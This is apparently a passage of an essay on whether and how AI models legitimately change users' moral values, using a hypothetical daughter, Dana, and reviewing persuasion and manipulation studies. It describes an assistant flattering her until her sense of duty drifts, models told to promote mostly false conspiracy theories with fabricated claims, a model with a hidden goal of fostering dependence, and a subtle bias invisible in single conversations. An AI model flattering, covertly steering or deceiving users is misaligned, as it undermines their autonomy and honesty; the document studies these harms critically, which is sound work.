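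Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, adopt a behavioural test of intent, which doesn't require a system to think as people do. A system aims at an outcome through an action if it

- has other actions available,
- can recognise when the outcome occurs,
- predicts that the action will lead to it, and
- benefits from the outcome.

They also consider incentives, meaning whether a behaviour increased the system's reward in training. If training rewarded replies that users liked, the assistant in version B had an incentive to agree with Dana. But the test would more easily show that the assistant was seeking her approval than that it was trying to reduce her visits to her father. Her new view of her duty may have been a by-product of its seeking that approval.

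The philosopher Michael Klenk's account covers by-products better. Klenk holds that manipulators influence someone without caring whether their method reveals reasons to think, feel or act as they wish. The assistant's agreement in version B didn't depend on whether Dana was right, which makes it a poor guide. Intent still matters to a court assigning blame, but it matters less to Dana, who wants to know whether she has good grounds for her new view.

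Franklin and his co-authors raise a related problem with the European Parliament's June 2023 amendments to the AI Act. The text prohibited certain ways of distorting people's behaviour but didn't mention their preferences. It could therefore miss a system that changed what people want without immediately changing what they do. Dana, for example, could have kept visiting for months after she stopped believing she should.

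### Four tests of the process

These accounts disagree about the word "manipulation", but together they suggest four questions that someone could put to a particular case.

- Could someone explain the influence to Dana without weakening it?
- Did she hear the opposing reasons, fairly presented?
- Could she have left?
- Would the same method have worked as well for the opposite conclusion?

The question about disclosure comes from Benn and Lazar. They think persuasion is suspect when it conceals a fact that would weaken it if known, such as that the seller is advertising the same product to someone else with a conflicting message. People don't need a detailed explanation. A smoker who sees a diseased lung on a cigarette packet knows roughly why it is there, and the picture still works. The arguments in version A would be just as good if Dana knew why the assistant gave both sides, but the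 agreement in version B would lose much of its value if she knew that users like agreement.

Trust complicates this test, since an influence may survive disclosure only because the person trusts its source. Benn and Lazar cite advertising research in which openly personalised advertisements from trusted brands worked better than covert ones, while open personalisation without that trust put people off. Similarly, after eight months Dana may trust the assistant so much that an admission of its bias reassures her.

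Presenting facts fairly takes more than stating them accurately. Suppose there are twelve relevant facts about the evening visits, six in favour and six against, and the assistant mentions all six against and one in favour. Dana could check every sentence and find no error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that accurate information can manipulate through selection. Noggle's ideal of attention explains how, because the selection would lead Dana to give some facts far too much weight.

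An assistant has to leave some things out and put something first, but that doesn't excuse every selection. The encyclopedia gives a good analogy: passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man to shove a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview. For Dana's assistant, a reasonable check would be whether her father recognised his own side in what it told her.

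A person can be formally free to leave and still find it hard in practice. Dana could have deleted the app on any evening in either version. In version A, she could also have continued the discussion with her brother and her friends. In version B, leaving became harder every month, because she would have had to rebuild those conversations first, and explaining it all to a friend already seemed like too much work.

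The question about the opposite conclusion rests on an observation by the philosopher Claudia Mills, quoted in the encyclopedia, that manipulators choose reasons for their effect, so a bad reason can serve as well as a good one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a two-sided discussion brings 60% of people to a conclusion when the better reasons support it and 20% when they don't, whereas flattery brings 60% to it either way. The odds that Dana is right then triple if the discussion convinced her, but are unchanged if flattery did.

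Researchers can try this by having one model argue for opposite conclusions. The comparison should keep the person and the facts the same. Dana and Ruben could move in opposite directions after equally honest discussions if his mother needs more help than her father does. When the reasons are evenly balanced, a fair discussion might lead to either answer equally often, so a method can fail this test without being manipulative. Version B looks bad because the assistant praised both of them without learning much about either parent.

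### Which Dana the adviser should serve

An assistant that tries to influence people only in acceptable ways still has to respond when their values seem to shift. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, considers a personalised adviser meant to help people live better by their own standards. It would keep one model of the user as they are, called a digital duplicate, and another of the person they would like to be, called the aspirational self. Its advice would aim to narrow the gap between them.

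Suppose the adviser believes that a user wants to be a strict vegetarian. A generous host offers the user a meat dish, the adviser mentions the vegetarian ideal, and the user replies that this isn't who they are. Lang gives three possible explanations: the adviser misunderstood the user from the start, the user's values have changed, or the user still holds the old value but disowns it, perhaps because it is hard to live up to. "I never believed that" suggests a misunderstanding and "I no longer believe that" suggests a change, but either could be an excuse or a sincere mistake.

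Lang calls the resulting difficulty the Anchoring Problem. An adviser that keeps serving the user's original values ("drops anchor") may obstruct real growth, while one that accepts every revision ("chases the horizon") may indulge passing moods and excuses. For example, a user who finds utilitarianism too demanding may have discovered a good objection to it or may only want to keep their money.

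Lang's solution is co-reasoning, in which the adviser and the user owe each other reasons. Users must defend the claim that their values have changed, but not the new value itself, and the adviser must explain any doubts about that claim. A sudden, large and poorly explained change requires more support than a small, well-explained one. The adviser can wait before revising its picture of the user, but it can't veto anything. Feeling estranged from the old value suggests that the change is real. If users instead feel they have betrayed themselves, the claimed change may be an excuse. Lang admits that such signs can mislead. Huckleberry Finn, for example, feels guilty about helping Jim escape slavery, but his guilt is no evidence that he should have turned Jim in.

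If Dana told such an adviser that she now owed her father only a weekend visit, it would ask what had changed and whether she had ever gone on a bad evening and been glad she did. That would be much better than version B. But after eight months of version B, she would honestly say that nightly care no longer felt like her duty, and by Lang's signs this would correctly count as a genuine change of values. Although the signs can separate genuine changes from excuses, they can't show whether a change is growth or drift, because both are genuine.

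Lang calls this danger the interference problem. Users may trust the machine's description of them more than their own, which can make a false description come true. The risk is greatest for people who consult their adviser constantly, are easily influenced and have few others to talk to. Lang suggests that the adviser should by default be cautious about influencing people, and expects that it would often send them to gain experience elsewhere. Lang points out that advertisers and relatives pose a similar danger. But by the fifth month of version B, Dana nearly fits Lang's description of a high-risk user, and no friend or relative is competing with the assistant.

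### Steps too small to question

Lang requires stronger proof for more sudden changes, so gradual drift receives the least scrutiny. Lang recognises that values can shift too subtly for anyone to notice until some event reveals the change. A co-reasoning adviser could reduce this problem by comparing Dana's present view with her views from both last week and six months ago.

Even a careful review of each conversation might miss the cause. Suppose that on 240 evenings Dana asks about a visit for which the reasons on each side are about equal. A fair assistant would favour staying at home on about 120 evenings, but hers does so on about 132, or 55%. No single reply is unreasonable, and someone who read them all couldn't be confident of a bias, because a fair assistant would have about a 7% chance of favouring staying at home on 132 evenings or more. The company could easily find the bias across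 a thousand such users. They would receive about 132,000 replies in favour of staying at home, while chance would rarely take a fair assistant's total more than a few hundred above 120,000.

Benn and Lazar use the term "stochastic manipulation" for influence that is unlikely to change any particular person but can shift a group. Moving a few voters in every hundred may decide an election. They argue that such influence doesn't seriously wrong the individuals, partly because an attempt with a small chance of success shows less disrespect than one that is almost sure to work. Dana's situation is different because Dana receives all 240 small pushes.

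The pushes may not add up. Benn and Lazar warn that repeated exposures to an advertisement, unlike repeated rolls of a die, aren't independent. Dana might grow tired of hearing that she deserves a rest, or each visit she skips might make the next one easier to skip. The arithmetic shows how a bias could escape notice, but we can't use it to work out how far the bias would move her.

A series of changes may fail Ammann's standard even if each change passes, because Dana can't redirect a process she hasn't noticed. This doesn't mean she should have approved each stage, which nobody expects of people who drift into careers, friendships and opinions. The obvious remedy is to show her the total change while she can still do something about it. If she sees in March how far her view has moved since October and decides to keep the new view, she has chosen the change.

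### Education, shock and love

Under a strict process criterion, most moral education would be illegitimate. Parents teach children to share through praise, disapproval and example, long before children can assess an argument. Adults appeal to feelings too, for instance by asking someone to imagine being treated unkindly. If a value is legitimate only when the person acquired it through reasons they could examine at the time, Dana's original sense of duty probably isn't legitimate either. Ammann hopes to test the account against parenting and education, but doesn't present it as ready for them.

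A defender can judge education by what it later allows people to do. A child who learnt to share through praise can ask at fifteen why sharing matters, hear different answers from friends and teachers, and perhaps reject the lesson. Ordinary upbringing is acceptable by this test, but version B might be too, since Dana can still reason after eight months of flattery.

Another difference is whether there was a better way to influence the person. Small children need some values before they can reason about values, so their parents have little choice but to instill some without reasoning. In a Stanford Encyclopedia example, a teacher manipulates a student into taking a class that later improves her capacity for critical self-reflection. Even if the result justifies the trick, it would have been better to persuade her openly. Dana was an adult with a settled view and a good reason for it, and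 the assistant could have discussed both with her.

People may also change for the better without hearing an argument. A father who despises gay people may stop when his son comes out to him. Dana might find her own father on the kitchen floor and start visiting every evening again. If only arguments counted as legitimate causes, neither change would qualify as moral progress.

Emotions, as well as arguments, can be a legitimate cause of moral change. Noggle's ideals allow that an emotion can suit a situation, and Dana's fear suits hers. She learns something from it about what her father needs, and she wouldn't have felt it if she had found him making tea. Love can likewise make the other father pay attention to someone he hadn't seen clearly because of his contempt. Each change depended on something real that the person could think about afterwards, whereas the flattery in version B would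 have worked just as well whatever Dana's father was like.

The best-known argument that manipulation is often harmless also concerns love. The philosopher Sarah Buss observes that courtship involves a good deal of manipulation and that people who value their autonomy may not object to it. One reply is that whatever people would accept in courtship isn't wrongful manipulation. An assistant's warmth is harder to excuse this way, because two people on a date both know that each is trying to make a good impression, while Dana may not know that the assistant's warmth could result from training on what users like.

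### Preventing a good change

An assistant might cause a change it shouldn't, but Ammann argues that preventing a legitimate change can also wrong someone. A society that systematically or arbitrarily stopped people from pursuing new values would be authoritarian, even if it left their existing values alone. It would deny them a say in how their own lives go. People have also been wrong about morality many times, which gives them a reason to protect their ability to change their minds.

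Ammann's standard would forbid pressing a button that instantly turned everyone in the world against war, unless the button somehow worked through a process that was legitimate for everyone involved. Ammann accepts that the standard will sometimes rule out good results, but fears that giving it up would risk much worse ones.

An assistant can obstruct change even if it never refuses to discuss anything. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of "value collapse", in which people replace a rich value with an explicit measure. Because people notice what they care about, they then attend more to what the measure captures and less to what it leaves out. Students who focus on their grade average, for example, may stop noticing whether they are curious. People usually correct a poor statement of their values by noticing what it misses, so the measure weakens the ability they would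 need to improve it.

Ammann expects advanced AI to make the problem worse because it can pursue explicit measures more effectively and in more areas of life. A human recruiter reading applications might notice a quality the firm hadn't thought to look for, whereas a system built to apply the existing criteria would miss it. Similarly, an assistant that recommends hobbies based on someone's present values may never suggest the one that would have given him a new value. Ammann grants that measures are often useful and that explicit values don't always narrow attention. An assistant could also counteract the narrowing by suggesting unfamiliar things.

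Lang's adviser could be vulnerable to value collapse, because it works from an explicit model of who the user wants to be. The user can revise the model only after noticing that something is missing, and the model influences which questions the adviser raises. Suppose the adviser records Dana's devotion to her father as seven visits a week. Visits are easy to count, so it congratulates her on a full week and asks about any evening she missed. She and the adviser may both fail to notice that her father enjoys her company more when she isn't exhausted.

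## Does conversation move people towards better moral views, or in any direction?

In version A, Dana reached a new view of her duty through conversation, and most people would count that in the view's favour. This assumes that discussion moves people more readily towards well-supported views than poorly supported ones. If it does, a change that came through months of honest talk is some evidence of progress, even before anyone settles what daughters owe their fathers. But we can apply the opposite-conclusion test to conversation in general. If a skilled talker can move people equally far in either direction, the change mostly shows which way the talker was leaning.

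The answer matters more for some ways of judging moral change than for others. Defenders of the process criterion hope that good arguments persuade people more often than bad ones. Those who rely on endorsement on reflection need the same hope, since people reflect partly by talking things over. Someone who judges by content will check the new view whatever the experiments find. The no-AI baseline measures how far Dana moved, whether or not she had good reasons.

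### Harsher and more lenient after five minutes

Teng and colleagues tested moral judgements directly in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They recruited 53 young adults (average age 23) at the University of Hong Kong and showed them eight short scenes. In one, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. In another, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. Participants rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9, talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the act again. For four scenes, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating, while for the other four, a different chatbot made small talk, for instance about cats and dogs. About two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight scenes once more.

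The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. At exactly 5, the direction was random. When arguing for leniency, the chatbot mentioned things like the pressure someone was under or whether the harm could be undone. When arguing for strictness, it brought up foreseeable harm or the duties of the person's role. It had instructions to work through questions and comparisons and never to reveal its direction.

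The main figures come from the 26 returning participants who experienced both kinds of push. When the chatbot argued for strictness, their average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44 immediately afterwards and was 4.67 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.49 to 7.10 and then to 6.97. After small talk, it stayed at about 5.4. Among all 47, ratings in the leniency condition fell slightly more, from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. Views about how severely to punish the wrongdoer changed much less consistently, and the overall effect had disappeared after two weeks.

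One chatbot led the same people to judge some acts more harshly and others more leniently. There are several problems with treating this as evidence that conversation can move people's moral views in any direction.

One problem is regression to the mean. People who give an extreme rating partly by chance tend to give a less extreme one next time. The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, which is the direction chance would have moved them anyway. The study's overall measure of persuasion doesn't remove this effect. It counts any move in the intended direction as positive for the persuading chatbot, but for small talk it counts rises as positive and falls as negative, so chance movements towards the middle cancel out only in the small-talk group.

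A better test in the supplement splits the small-talk scenes by their first rating. Immediately after the conversation, ratings had moved significantly more with persuasion than with small talk, both towards leniency (p = 0.045) and towards strictness (p = 0.008), so chance doesn't explain the immediate effect. By the follow-up, ratings had also fallen for the small-talk scenes first rated above 5, while the persuaded ratings stayed where they were. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between the two had narrowed. Their test compares the second rating with the third, whereas the lasting effect is the difference between the first and the third. The matching test for strictness found no significant difference.

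The reported effect sizes also need care. The largest effect at follow-up is 2.069 standard deviations in the abstract but 2.269 in the main text. Either would be enormous for a five-minute chat, and the effect on the study's overall measure was only 0.18 immediately and 0.41 after two weeks. The changes in rating points are easier to interpret.

Nobody discussed the scenes with a chatbot that wasn't trying to change their ratings, so five minutes of thinking about the teacher and the ruler might have moderated people's judgements without any persuasion. Both pushes were also towards the middle of the scale. Someone who rated the teacher 8 may have overlooked the pressures of the classroom, and someone who rated him 3 may have overlooked the child. If both ended up nearer 5 because they noticed what they had missed, conversation improved both judgements. If a chatbot moved people from 5 to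 2 as easily as from 5 to 8, that would be much stronger evidence that it can move them in any direction.

Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants didn't notice the influence. This is weak evidence, because one chatbot was discussing a moral question and the other was chatting about pets. A person can also find an argument convincing while knowing that the speaker wants to persuade them. It would have been better to ask participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do.

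### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Researchers can check factual claims more easily than moral ones, so the clearest comparisons of sound and unsound persuasion concern facts. The best-known study of evidence changing people's beliefs is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), in which Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to name a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. GPT-4 then responded to the specific reasons each person gave. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

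In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to find out why this worked by removing possible causes one at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. The effect persisted when they told people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the replies, replaced the dialogue with one tailored message, or told the AI to inform people rather than persuade them. It weakened substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments, which suggests that people who believe in conspiracies respond to evidence.

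But these experiments measure persuasion in only one direction. People who respond to facts might respond just as well to false claims that sound like facts. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. The table gives the average change in belief on a 100-point scale. The instructions allowed the model to lie in every row except the third.

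| Model | Change after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with instructions to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

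On average, GPT-4o raised belief in mostly false theories about as much as it lowered it. In the first experiment, though, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when it argued against a theory, compared with only 7% when it argued for one. If a model is equally likely to take either side, a person who moved that far is about 2.3 times as likely to have heard it argue against the theory as for it. The size of the average shift is almost no evidence of which side the model took.

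The instruction to be truthful cut persuasion towards the theories by about two-thirds and left persuasion against them roughly as strong. This was partly because the model changed sides in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, and belief fell by 14 points in those. When GPT-5.2 was told to promote a theory, with no instruction to be truthful, it argued against the theory in most conversations, and belief fell by 14 points on average. Truth had an advantage in these cases because of what the models would say, not because listeners could tell good evidence from bad. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues call the mechanism "truth-blind from the receiver's side".

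Truthful claims can also mislead. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a theory still raised belief in it by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the first two experiments and by 5.1 points in the truthful one. The model could still mislead by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

Two other results are more encouraging. After people had heard arguments for a theory, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims lowered their belief to below its starting level. In the fourth experiment, participants also drafted social media posts. Arguments against a theory cut the share who would publicly post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while arguments for one raised that share by no more than 9, whichever model made the arguments. People may be more careful about claims they have to defend in public. Dana had to defend her changing view to other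 people only in version A.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also compares persuasion for true and false claims, and includes human persuaders. Truth had an advantage only when people were confident at the start and discussed the claim in a conversation. In the paper's fourth experiment, this advantage was significant for human persuaders but not for language models. Humans may be worse at deliberate deception, or the models may be so persuasive that truth makes less difference. The paper also suggests that models may argue better for positions they already favour, which could look like an advantage for truth. Dana was confident at first that she owed nightly care, so truth might have had some advantage with her, but people probably consult assistants most often when they feel unsure.

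### Volume of information

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured what makes a chatbot persuasive by testing 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They gave the models one of eight strategies, including storytelling and moral reframing, which ties a proposal to values the listener already holds. The most effective strategy, supplying plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

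Models were also less accurate when they made more claims. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the facts-and-evidence strategy, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, since telling one model to fabricate information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. People apparently responded to the amount of information and didn't discount it much for being inaccurate.

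Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI could surpass even elite human persuaders, because it can produce large amounts of information almost instantly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI already surpasses them in written conversation. Its first study compared AI with ordinary online participants, top performers from a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions.

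If models persuade mainly by making factual claims, some apparent changes in values may really be changes in factual belief. If an assistant gave Dana twenty-five claims about exhaustion among carers, she might think she no longer believed that a daughter has a duty to provide care. On learning that half the claims were false, she might realise that she still believed it.

A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of its immediate effect remained. Giving a model information about the user added less than half a point to the effect on average, which suggests that a stored profile needn't make an assistant much more persuasive. But these profiles came from questionnaires, and an assistant might be more persuasive if a user had confided in it about their father for eight months.

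### Influence people don't notice

A writing assistant can influence people without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that favoured one answer, which affected what they wrote and shifted the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

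*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a larger study that several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, published in March 2026. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Those whose autocomplete suggestions favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to that view on a five-point scale than those who wrote unaided. The roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions also moved towards it. Reading the same arguments as a list had less effect. In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about topics such as the death penalty and fracking. Their views also moved towards the assistant's position, compared with opinions they had given weeks earlier.

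Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that most participants didn't think the assistant had influenced them, and about three-quarters called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Telling people about the assistant's bias, either before or after they used it, didn't reduce the shift in their views.

Warnings work better in some other settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports that warnings about mistakes made people less likely to pick up an AI's bias in a classification task. In one experiment, people who were warned still followed the AI's wrong suggestions while it was helping them, but copied its bias less once they worked alone. A warning may be easier to act on in a classification task, which has right answers, than in an essay about the death penalty. Distrust can also block good influence.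 *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot was less able to correct economic misconceptions when people thought it was politically biased, even though its instructions forbade deception.

These results make it harder to test an influence by disclosing it. Factual arguments against conspiracy theories still persuaded people who knew that the AI wanted to change their minds, as one would hope. But biased autocomplete also still influenced people who were told about the bias. If Dana learns that her assistant tends to agree with users and still holds her new view, the view may rest on good reasons, or the warning may not have worked.

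One also can't reliably judge a conversation's influence from its transcript. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in Britain and the United States ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. The model had a harmful hidden goal, such as making the user dependent on it, or a helpful one, or none. In each case, it had a profile of some users but not others. People rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved by an average of about 16 points, up or down, though the typical person's rating hardly moved.

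Existing tools for detecting manipulation barely predicted how much people's beliefs changed. The best measure, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14 with the size of the change. Models that predicted the change directly did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. Apparently, a conversation can look manipulative without changing anyone's beliefs, and gentle steering can change them a lot. *Measuring Models' Manipulation*, a summary of the study, notes that the study did not analyze belief change when the model served the user's interests, so we can't compare the effects of helpful and harmful goals to see whether good advice has an advantage. The study also measured beliefs only immediately after the conversation.

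### When nobody tells the model to persuade

Most assistants aren't told to change their users' minds. Hewitt and colleagues compared the influence of ordinary models with that of deliberative polls, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. In these polls, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts before giving their opinions again. The researchers used 65 proposals from four American polls. Talking with a chatbot about a proposal tended to shift average opinion in the same direction as deliberation, both on political issues (p = 0.02) and on questions about AI (p = 0.01). People who talked with a chatbot about travel showed no such pattern.

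This is some of the best evidence that ordinary conversation with AI can lead people to sensible views, at least for readers who think well of deliberative polls. The organisers of a poll still have to choose the experts and the reading, and Hewitt and colleagues point out that two processes can reach similar conclusions by different routes. But deliberation narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on average, and the chatbot conversations didn't narrow it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that models tell users what they want to hear more than human opponents do.

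In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues assigned 266 people to controversial topics. Those in the two chatbot groups spent at least ten minutes debating a model that began by opposing their view. People barely changed their opinions, but the model's position moved substantially towards theirs. Both moved more when the model had personal information about the user, and people misjudged how much it had influenced them. Exchanges in which participants told personal stories were the most likely to shift either side. Dana tells her assistant personal stories nearly every evening, so even if it started out defending her father, it might soon stop.

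Teng and colleagues' participants may have changed their views more because they had little at stake in what happened in a stranger's classroom. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people defend moral views tied to their identity more strongly than casual ones. Dana's duty to her father is presumably part of how she sees herself, so the small effect in this experiment may better predict how much one evening's conversation would change her view.

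### What people can do without AI

Human conversations can have lasting effects too. In deep canvassing, a canvasser listens without judging and encourages the voter to connect an issue with their own experience. In *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) studied 56 canvassers who had conversations of about ten minutes with voters in Miami. Voters who talked about transgender people, and about times when others had judged them for being different, became less prejudiced than voters who talked about recycling. The difference lasted at least three months, longer than the two-week effect that Teng and colleagues contrast with earlier evidence that conformity to other people's opinions fades within three days.

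In later experiments on attitudes to immigrants, Kalla and Broockman found that canvassers had no effect when they used arguments alone, but reduced prejudice for at least four months when they also exchanged personal stories with people. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues found that language models were less persuasive when told to use deep canvassing than when simply told to persuade. The topics may explain some of the difference, since facts matter more to opinions on tax policy and conspiracy theories than to prejudice. A chatbot also has no experiences of its own to share.

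Ethics classes rely more on argument. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses to study either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. The students read an article, could watch a video, and joined a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. Campus receipts showed that the share of meals with meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. This is unusually good evidence that moral discussion can change what people do. The students could also object to the arguments in front of one another, much as Dana did with her friends.

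We can't tell from either experiment whether conversation favours better views, because no canvassers tried to make voters more prejudiced and no class argued for factory farming. Many people would call both changes progress, but they would be judging the content of the new views. A canvasser who exchanged stories with voters about being cheated by foreigners might also have produced a lasting change, towards more prejudice.

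### Testing good and bad arguments for the same conclusion

On factual questions, the evidence so far suggests that truth has only a modest advantage in persuading listeners, and that much depends on whether the speaker is willing to mislead them. The evidence on moral questions comes mainly from one small experiment, in which the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle. So if we know only that Dana's views changed through conversation, we have weak evidence that they improved. The evidence is stronger if we also know that she heard accurate facts from someone who would have told her the other side too.

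A better moral experiment would have to compare sound and unsound persuasion without the researchers deciding which moral conclusion is true. They could choose two opposed views, such as that a grown child owes a frail parent daily care and that regular visits and paid help are enough. For each view, they would write one strong argument and one with a serious flaw, such as a false premise or a missing step. The arguments should match in length, tone and number of claims, and people on both sides should agree on which ones are flawed. A chatbot would then discuss one of the four arguments with each participant.

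Researchers should assign arguments to participants at random, not by their first ratings, so that regression to the mean affects every group equally. Another group should discuss the question with a chatbot that takes no side. Afterwards, everyone should say what they thought the chatbot was trying to do, then give their view again several weeks later. If individual changes vary about as much as they did in Shen and colleagues' study, an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference between strong and flawed arguments would require about 475 people in each group. Some participants should keep talking with the chatbot for months, because people who spot a bad argument at first might stop noticing it after hearing it many times.

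The researchers would need a way to undo the effects of the flawed arguments. Corrections reversed false beliefs about conspiracies but did nothing for people who had written with a biased assistant, so the researchers would be safest choosing questions on which either answer is defensible. If the flawed arguments were as persuasive as the strong ones, the discussions in version A would give us little reason to think Dana was right, though they would still have been fairer to her father than the flattery in version B.

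## Can a change over months be traced to the assistant?

In an experiment, researchers decide who talks to a chatbot, so they can compare those people with others who don't. But Dana started using an assistant for her own reasons, and in the same eight months she got a new job and her father had a bad winter. Her answers to moral questions would probably have varied a little even if nothing had happened.

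### How much answers vary without persuasion

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured this variation by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 choices, and six of them came up twice in every session. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks, and nobody tried to persuade them of anything.

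When asked the same question repeatedly, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average. They were most consistent when seven of the eight considerations favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the considerations were evenly split. Two answers from one person will differ more often than this. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, independently on each occasion, will give two different answers 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. A researcher who asked Dana a hard question about her father once in October and once in May could have had nearly a one in three chance of recording a change even if her values had stayed the same.

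Keswani and colleagues tried to separate inconsistency from real change. For each person and session, they fitted a statistical model that predicted the person's choices from the patients' features. They then checked how closely the predictions from each person's models matched across sessions, using 10,000 random pairs of patients. Of the 404 people, 147 had relatively stable answers and stable models, 153 had neither, and 49 had stable answers but changing models. The remaining 55 had unstable answers but stable models, which suggests that they were applying much the same standard inconsistently.

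This separation is rough. A model with eight features fitted to only 60 choices is imprecise, so two models of an unchanged person will disagree somewhat, especially if the person answers erratically. The researchers also split people at the median, so about half would count as unstable however consistent everyone was. The best sign of real change is that models from sessions further apart agreed less, though this trend was weak, with a correlation of −0.12. Inconsistency alone should produce about as much disagreement after three days as after ten.

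Even a real change can be hard to interpret. Many people relied on fewer features in later sessions, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered most to them or were tired of the task. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation applies to a particular person, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons. Their study covered only days, and they expect larger changes over longer periods.

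### Looking for distorted values in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as ordinary coding help. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,000 or so, and the researchers worked from its ratings and summaries without reading the conversations.

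They regard people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are inauthentic, or their actions don't fit their values. A value judgement is inauthentic if it isn't true to the person's own values. In their example, someone knows that a forest matters ecologically, but an assistant pressures them without their noticing, and they come to think that economic needs should override protecting it. The opposite change could be inauthentic too.

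Since transcripts seldom reveal what people really value, the researchers mostly rated the *potential* for distortion. For value judgements, the scale has four levels:

- **None:** the assistant helps users clarify their own values.
- **Mild:** users occasionally ask for its opinion on values but keep the final say.
- **Moderate:** users regularly rely on it to tell them what is right or wrong, including whether they are good people.
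- **Severe:** users systematically hand their moral judgement over to it.

To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on this scale and six others. Claude's rating matched the label exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. A model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe", so the second figure is only limited evidence of accuracy. In a separate check, the screening step wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. The resulting rates are therefore approximate, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge.

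Severe potential for distorting beliefs about reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorting value judgements was rarer, but appeared in more than one in 10,000. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one form of distortion, compared with less than 1% for software development.

The value judgements were most often about the character of someone in the user's life. In one group of conversations, the assistant called romantic partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. The users kept asking for verdicts and accepted them with little reasoning of their own. Dana's version B is similar, but with a father instead of a partner.

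Yet the scale would probably miss most of version B. Under the instructions to Claude, an assistant doesn't distort a user's value judgements by merely validating them, but only by making confident moral judgements of its own, for instance about a third person. The evening when Dana's assistant called her father toxic might count, but the many evenings when it agreed that he had been selfish might not. Some of those evenings could count as distorting her beliefs instead, if the assistant accepted a false account of what he had done.

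Anthropic, whose researchers led the study, describes AI's influence on personal matters as helpful in the vast majority of cases. That may be true, but a low rate of severe distortion potential doesn't show it. The ratings measure how often an assistant might have distorted someone's judgement, and a conversation with no such potential still may not have helped the person.

### Why finding no distorted values means little

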